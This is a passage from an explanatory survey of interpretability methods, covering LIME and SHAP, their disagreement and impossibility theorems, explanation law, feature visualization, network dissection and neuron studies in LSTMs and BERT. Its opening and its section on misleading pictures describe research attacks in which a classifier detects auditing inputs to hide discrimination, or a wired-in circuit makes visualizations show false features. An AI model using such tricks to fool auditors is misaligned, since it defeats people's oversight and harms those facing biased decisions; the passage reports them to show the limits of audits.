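Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit these unrealistic inputs. They built a classifier that made discriminatory decisions on real records but switched to a harmless rule when it detected a record that LIME or SHAP had altered. It detected altered records with a random forest trained to tell them from real ones.

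They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The underlying classifiers used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless rule used an irrelevant feature they had added or, for the loans, the size of the repayments relative to income.

LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the COMPAS and communities datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants, even though the altered classifiers made exactly the same decisions on real records as the discriminatory originals. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of communities cases and 85% of loan cases, but the altered classifiers matched the original decisions only 91%, 75% and 80% of the time. When the harmless rule combined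 two features, the success rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for communities.

The attack needs someone who intends to deceive and knows which explanation method an auditor will use, so it doesn't show that ordinary models hide their biases this way. But it does show that a clean LIME or SHAP report is poor evidence of fairness when the company being audited controls the model. An auditor with real records could catch these classifiers by comparing decisions across groups, since they still discriminate against real people. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

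### When explanations disagree

Explanations can also conflict without any attempt to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists didn't mind if the raw numbers differed, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

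The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across image patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

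Some of this disagreement is expected. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the second measures how much each feature contributes relative to a baseline. A feature can matter a lot in one sense and little in the other, so a conflict doesn't prove that either method is wrong.

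People using these methods had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a follow-up study with COMPAS explanations, 86% of responses came from participants who either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanations agree more. That would spare users the choice, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

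### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably answer such questions for flexible models. Their theorem covers every linear method that shares the completeness property of integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

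A model whose only feature is income shows why. Completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. If two models both give the applicant 60 points and average 40 across all applicants, income gets +20 in both. But near the applicant's current income, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, so the applicant can't tell from the +20 which model they are facing.

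The theorem extends this to many features and to any two patterns of behaviour near the input. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way nearby and another way further off. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

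specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than random guessing. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly detects a behaviour and correctly rules it out, each measured on the worst model for the test. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which their theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

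Despite these results, Shapley scores still correctly divide the difference from the baseline, but people often infer more from them than that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival, an inference the theorem shows to be invalid.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, researchers can run the model on the changed inputs directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small but real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. In related work, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that scoring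 groups of features together can succeed.

### Why they persisted for tabular data

LIME and SHAP suit loan applications, insurance claims and patient records better than images, because these records usually come as rows of named values. A loan officer can interpret a score of −22 for missed payments, but a radiologist can't interpret a score for one pixel. The methods also work on almost any model, so a company can replace its decision trees with a neural network and keep the same reports. Speed also helped, since in 2016 LIME could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though an image network took about ten minutes.

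Many tabular models are also simple enough for the methods to work well. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or similar methods in their daily work. Bilodeau and colleagues list medical uses in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and clinical trials.

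The same procedure works on language models. One can delete sentences from a prompt, or leave out retrieved documents, and compare the answers. But each deletion requires another run of the model, and sentences that depend on each other interact much as income and repayment record do in the loan example.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse-action notice. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A list of the most negative SHAP values looks much like such a notice, but the law doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method.

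In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman whom an algorithm had judged not creditworthy enough for a phone contract. The company had refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, the court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that actually produced the result. The court said that a complex formula isn't enough, but that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough.

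*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also gives people the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include some used in credit and insurance, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide the same right.

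Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

None of these laws requires a Shapley value, and a Shapley value may not provide the explanation they do require. Suppose the lender turns down the applicant with a high income and a poor record, who scored 30. Compared with someone who has a low income and a poor record, SHAP gives income +20 and the record 0, which offers no reason for the refusal. Compared with the average applicant in the earlier example, it gives income +12.5 and the record −22.5, so the lender would name the record in the notice. Running the model again with a clean record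 gives 80, which shows the applicant what would have changed the result. Article 86 also entitles the applicant to know whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it, which none of these calculations shows.

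## Feature visualization and network dissection in image models

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't show what happens in between. To look inside image classifiers, researchers often started with single neurons. They used feature visualization to picture what activates a neuron, and network dissection to label the neuron. Both methods assume that single neurons are worth explaining, and researchers have argued more about that assumption than about the methods.

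### Drawing a picture that activates a neuron

Neuroscientists sometimes study a brain cell by looking for the stimulus that makes it fire most strongly. Feature visualization applies the same idea to artificial neurons, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). It starts from an image x of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the neuron's activation a(x):

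x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. This procedure, gradient ascent, uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but for a neuron instead of a class score, and it alters the image instead of colouring it in. For a channel in a convolutional network, a(x) is usually the average activation over all positions.

In the two-pixel network, the edge neuron is max(0, left − right). As long as the left pixel is brighter, the gradient is 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. Each gradient ascent step brightens the left pixel and darkens the right, until the left is white and the right is black. The resulting picture of an edge correctly shows what the neuron detects.

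In a real network, the same procedure mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the problem in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The image fills with fine, repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. To get a legible picture, researchers add a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximise

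a(x) − λR(x)

or restrict the search in some other way. Such restrictions are known as regularization, and most of them belong to one of three families:

- Penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This removes noise but also discourages genuine edges.
- Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
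- Search only among images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. The pictures look the most realistic, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

With enough regularization, feature visualization becomes much like searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most. Searching is simpler, but photographs also contain things that merely appear alongside whatever activates the neuron. If the top photographs all show dogs on lawns, the neuron might be responding to the fur or to the grass. Gradient ascent pushes the image toward grass only if grass raises the activation.

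A single synthetic picture can still show only part of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, Olah and colleagues got a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

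### Photographs were more helpful

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the synthetic pictures help people predict what a neuron does (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They used Inception V1, the classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

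The ten people in the main comparison were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected by chance without any reference images. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Photographs had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw just one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs.

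The synthetic pictures clearly contained useful information, but the test favoured photographs in one respect, because the images participants had to judge were photographs too. Someone who wrongly believes that the dog neuron responds to grass will usually still choose correctly, since the next photograph that strongly activates it probably also shows a lawn. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main argument for synthetic pictures, which is that they separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. It also used only photographs with very high or very low activations, so it doesn't show how well people can predict a moderate response.

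### Pictures that can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how to build a neuron whose picture has nothing to do with its response to photographs. They took a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and wired the three together:

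B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the k in the first line forces B to zero, so the new neuron A copies the feather neuron. For a synthetic picture, C is zero and A copies the donut neuron. A researcher who runs gradient ascent on A will therefore see a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

The detector was right 99.49% of the time. After adding this circuit to every neuron in the last layer of Inception V1, the team could shuffle the pictures among the neurons or replace one with the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique needed no detector and relied on synthetic pictures activating neurons much more strongly than photographs do. It gave all 512 neurons in one layer of another network nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

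Like Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, this attack requires someone who sets out to deceive. It means that a regulator can't rely on feature visualization to audit a model that someone else trained, but it doesn't mean that pictures from ordinary networks are wrong. To check ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues generated pictures for the output neurons of an unmodified Inception V1, such as the "cat" neuron, and measured which neurons in earlier layers each picture activated. If the picture shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as those photographs.

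On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic pictures scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of the same class, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, which covers output neurons in one network. A synthetic picture can differ from a photograph in most details and still exaggerate the right feature, as a caricature does, and Borowski and colleagues' participants learned something from the pictures. But the check shows that a picture can activate a neuron by a different route through the network than photographs do.

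Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Gradient ascent searches for the image where a neuron's activation peaks, but two neurons can peak at the same image and behave differently everywhere else. Suppose a user knows the images that activate a neuron most and least, along with both activations. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the neuron's response to other images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the two extremes. Like the theorem about SHAP, this one describes the worst case, and real neurons may be much more predictable. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to generate ideas but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

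Displays of a neuron's strongest real examples have held up better. They need no regularization, people find them easier to use, and several later labelling methods start from them, as do automated explanations of neurons in language models. But Geirhos and colleagues note that these displays can be manipulated too, and the strongest examples may not be typical. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) describe a neuron in a network that generates pictures of living rooms. People who saw the 20 images that most activated the neuron labelled it "sofa". Across 1,000 images, it was often active on ceilings, and an automatic method labelled it "ceiling".

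### Network dissection, step by step

That automatic method was a version of network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). In feature visualization, a person has to decide what a picture shows, whereas network dissection scores each neuron against a fixed list of concepts, so researchers can compare whole layers and networks.

1. Collect images in which people have already marked the concepts. The team merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
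2. Run the network on every image and record the neuron's activation at each position. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the highlighted pixels M(x) with the pixels L(x) that people labelled with a concept, using intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset: IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|.
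5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.
6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. This number of "unique detectors" gives no extra credit for ten neurons that all detect lamps.

Suppose the dataset has only two images. In the first, the neuron highlights 40 pixels and a lamp covers 60, with 30 pixels in both, so their union is 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 pixels. The second image has no lamp, but the neuron highlights 10 pixels of a white plate. The IoU for "lamp" is (30 + 0)/(70 + 10) = 0.375. Now suppose that 200 pixels in the two images are white, including 40 of the 50 that the neuron highlights. The IoU for "white" is 40/(50 + 200 − 40) = 0.19. More of the highlighted pixels are white than belong to a lamp, but the neuron gets the label "lamp" because it highlights only 40 of the 200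 white pixels.

The 0.04 cut-off is low. If the highlighted area and the concept are the same size, a neuron can pass when only about 8% of the pixels it highlights belong to the concept, so the term "detector" overstates what some of these neurons do. However, the 0.5% threshold lowers scores for common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a neuron that highlights only that concept can't score much above 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

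"Network Dissection" also reports how people rated its automatic labels for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, people had found 194 of the 256 neurons interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these neurons, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only choose from the concepts in its dataset, Broden, which had few suitable names for the simple patterns that first-layer neurons detect.

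Early layers had more detectors for colours and textures, and later layers had more for objects and parts. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than those trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected given that its input images had no colour.

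### What happened when the layer was rotated

A neuron could match a concept only because most directions in the layer match some concept. In the two-pixel network, for example, the neurons output left − right and left + right when the left pixel is brighter. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives values proportional to the left pixel and the right pixel, which are just as easy to label, so the original neurons have no special status.

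Bau and colleagues tested whether the same was true of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They applied a random rotation to its 256-dimensional activation space, treated the new axes as neurons, and repeated the dissection. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer can undo any such rotation exactly, so the rotation changed how well the axes matched human concepts without changing the network's outputs.

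If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, a random set of axes should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did. The large drop suggests that training had lined up many concepts with individual neurons. This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues, who had seen no difference between neurons and random mixtures of them. However, they had looked at example images instead of counting matches. Olah and colleagues reported that, in their experience, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

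The experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen set of directions would match concepts better. TCAV and sparse autoencoders both look for such directions. A high number of detectors also doesn't mean that a network performs well. Adding batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

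### Are selective neurons important?

A neuron that responds to lamps may contribute little to the classifier's answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied this with a measure called class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If these averages are 6 and 2, the selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

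Morcos and colleagues then ablated neurons one at a time, fixing each one's activation at zero, and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a digit classifier, a neuron's selectivity barely correlated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of this effect came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In an ImageNet classifier, too, selective neurons mattered no more than others. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or generating images that strongly activate them, may be misleading.

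Network dissection measures how well a neuron's activity matches a visual concept, such as lamps, rather than how selective the neuron is for a class of image. A neuron that responds only to lamps may be active for images of bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, which would make its class selectivity low.

Ablation can also understate the importance of neurons that do the same job, because removing one of them has little effect even when the job is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing neurons one at a time made selectivity look unimportant, but removing many together suggested that it was mildly beneficial. And ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons.

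Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding the average selectivity of all neurons to the quantity that training minimises, with a multiplier that could discourage or encourage selectivity. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, discouraging it reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. With the strongest encouragement, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

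A network could have satisfied the new training objective by moving its selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them, much as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective direction. Even that direction was less selective in the altered networks, so the training had reduced selectivity and not just moved it.

These results show that an image classifier can work well with few class-selective neurons. But they don't show that an ordinary classifier, trained without the extra objective, doesn't use its selective neurons. Anyone who wants to explain an existing network needs to know whether it uses them.

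### What breaks when neurons are removed

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), including three of the inventors of network dissection, argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy barely reflects the damage that removing a specialized neuron should cause.

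For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. Some of these drops must be due to chance, because the largest of 365 changes will look large even if all of them are noise. To control for this, the researchers rotated the layer at random, as in the dissection experiment, and removed the rotated axes one at a time. Removing a neuron generally did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did.

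Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that selective neurons matter no more than others for overall accuracy, but they found that selectivity predicted how much a neuron mattered to its most affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some neurons were important for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed neurons in groups. They used VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of places, and tested how well it could tell ski resorts from everything else. The original network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, the four that mattered most for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

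| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 neurons barely affected accuracy over all classes, lowering it from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other kinds of places. The neurons that mattered to the most classes also tended to match their labels best. This helps explain the disagreement over selectivity, because a good snow detector helps recognize many scenes, so it needn't be selective for any one of them.

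This study also replaced Broden's hand-made labels with a segmentation model, a network trained to mark the objects in an image. Researchers could then dissect a network using images nobody had labelled, including images the network itself had generated. *GAN Dissection* had already used such a model to study generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers. A GAN's neurons help produce the image, so a researcher can change a neuron's activity and see how the image changes.

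In a network that generates churches, turning off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels and left the buildings in place. Where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the network filled in the wall. In conference rooms, turning off the corresponding neurons removed most people, curtains and windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. The researchers suspect that the network had not learned to draw a conference room without tables and chairs. Turning on door neurons added doors of a suitable size and style to buildings, but not to the sky or trees, because later layers can override the neurons.

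The most practical result was a way to repair flawed images. By looking at the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, a person could find 20 neurons associated with visible flaws in about ten minutes. Turning these neurons off improved a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while turning off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time.

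Together, these experiments show that the labels often identify neurons that affect a network's output, at least in image models from this period. They give less support to the idea that each concept has its own neuron. Objects usually depended on several neurons, and one network that generates living rooms had 65 neurons that matched sofas.

### Longer labels and written descriptions

Network dissection labels each neuron with a single concept, even if the neuron responds to several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the program starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one more concept, and repeats.

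They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another classifier of places. Network dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, and the longer formulas showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some improvement is inevitable, since a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one. The improved average is still low, which leaves much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

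Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Neurons with strange formulas weren't always polysemantic. For example, one neuron had the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

Both methods also reduce a neuron's activation to on or off, and the 0.5% threshold discards all but its strongest responses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which can show that the neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to foxes. It tests each explanation by measuring how well the explanation predicts the neuron's actual activations. *CoSy* (2024) also points out that dissection and logical formulas need images with labelled pixels and mainly suit convolutional networks,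 where each neuron has a grid of activations to compare with the labels.

Newer methods replace network dissection's fixed list of concepts with ordinary language. MILAN (2022) trains a second network to describe the images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect (2022) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to choose the words that best fit a neuron's responses, so nobody has to label any pixels. MAIA (2024) gives a language model that can process images tools for running experiments on a neuron. The model can generate or edit an image, measure the neuron's response and revise its description. If the images that activate a neuron most all show dogs on lawns, those images alone can't establish whether it responds to the dog or the lawn, but the model can remove the lawn and see whether the neuron still responds.

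Some researchers continue to improve the original overlap score. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (November 2025) points out that Mu and Andreas's search can miss the best formula because it discards most candidates at every step. The paper introduces a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. The guarantee covers only formulas built from the concepts in the dataset, so a neuron that responds to vertical rails will still get a label like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" if the dataset has no concept for rails.

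## Reading single neurons in language models, from LSTM cells to automated explanations

Researchers studied single neurons in language models much as they did in image models, by looking for what activated each neuron most. They had less need for synthetic pictures because they could colour each character or word of a text by the neuron's activation and look for patterns. The earliest studies found some very clear ones.

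### Cells for quotation marks, sentiment and grammar

Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory consists of neurons called cells. At each step, the network updates a cell's value c:

c ← f × c + i × g

Here g is the new content, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current and earlier input. The cell keeps its old value if f is 1 and i is 0, and replaces it with g if f is 0 and i is 1. A cell could therefore track quotations by switching on at an opening quotation mark, holding its value, and resetting at the closing mark.

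Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found that trained LSTMs contain cells that track recognizable features of text. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line break. Others tracked comments in the code, the conditions of "if" statements and the depth of indentation. The quotation cell kept its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could only learn directly from dependencies of up to 100 characters. The researchers suspected that the cell had learned from short quotations and generalized to longer ones. Their evidence is a handful of passages coloured by cell activation, which don't show how common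 such cells are or whether the network's predictions depend on them.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 cells solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier to the cells' final values to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that it relied heavily on one cell. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 cells.

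The cell also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers fixed it at +1, the network generated positive reviews, and at −1 it generated negative ones, though some of these contained positive sentences. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used the same method to control the tone of fake reviews. But this was one network trained on one kind of text, in which sentiment helps to predict almost everything that follows. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the full network did slightly worse than a linear classifier that used only short sequences of words (95.22% against 95.64%).

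The most thorough of these early studies was about grammar. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with the nearer noun, "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, ablated each of its 1,300 neurons in turn, and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Chance is 50%. Two neurons stood out:

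| Sentence | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets… | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |

Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. Their gates worked much like those of the imaginary quotation cell. Neuron 988 stored the number of a singular subject until the verb, and the noun in between did not change the stored value. Neuron 1150, which had strong connections to both number neurons, tracked whether a phrase separated the subject from its verb.

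Ablating single neurons did no harm in short sentences, so the network must have had a second way of tracking number. Lakretz and colleagues left out the two number neurons and trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the others. The probe was accurate just after the subject, but once the network had read "cars", it was wrong about "boy" almost every time, because these neurons encoded the number of the most recent noun. The network therefore had a distributed mechanism for easy cases and two specialized neurons for hard ones. The main findings held for networks trained from other random starting weights.

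This is much stronger evidence than a coloured passage, since it shows what the neurons do, how they do it and what fails without them. A less careful test could easily have missed them. On a set of natural sentences, ablating the plural neuron lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular one had no comparable effect.

### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron in BERT, a transformer that turns sentences into vectors, seemed to represent different concepts in different collections of text. Someone who searched only one collection would have been confident in the wrong label. They searched four collections, 624,712 sentences in all, for the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about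 the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated them.

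The researchers traced the problem partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten come from a different cluster in each collection. Some directions had a more stable meaning. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. When they combined the novels and the Wikipedia passages, the same was true of 7.4% of pairs.

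Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of BERT's final vector for a marker at the start of the sentence, not a hidden value inside an MLP layer. Those coordinates have no privileged basis, so there was less reason to expect them to be special. The finding about random directions may therefore not apply to MLP neurons. The warning about datasets applies to any method that relies on top examples, and the researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, especially if researchers search a varied collection of text, but accepts that it could still occur.

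### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Other researchers started from a property, such as tense or gender, and looked for the neurons that encoded it. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trained a linear probe to predict the property and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Researchers usually checked such a ranking by testing how well a probe did with only the top few neurons.

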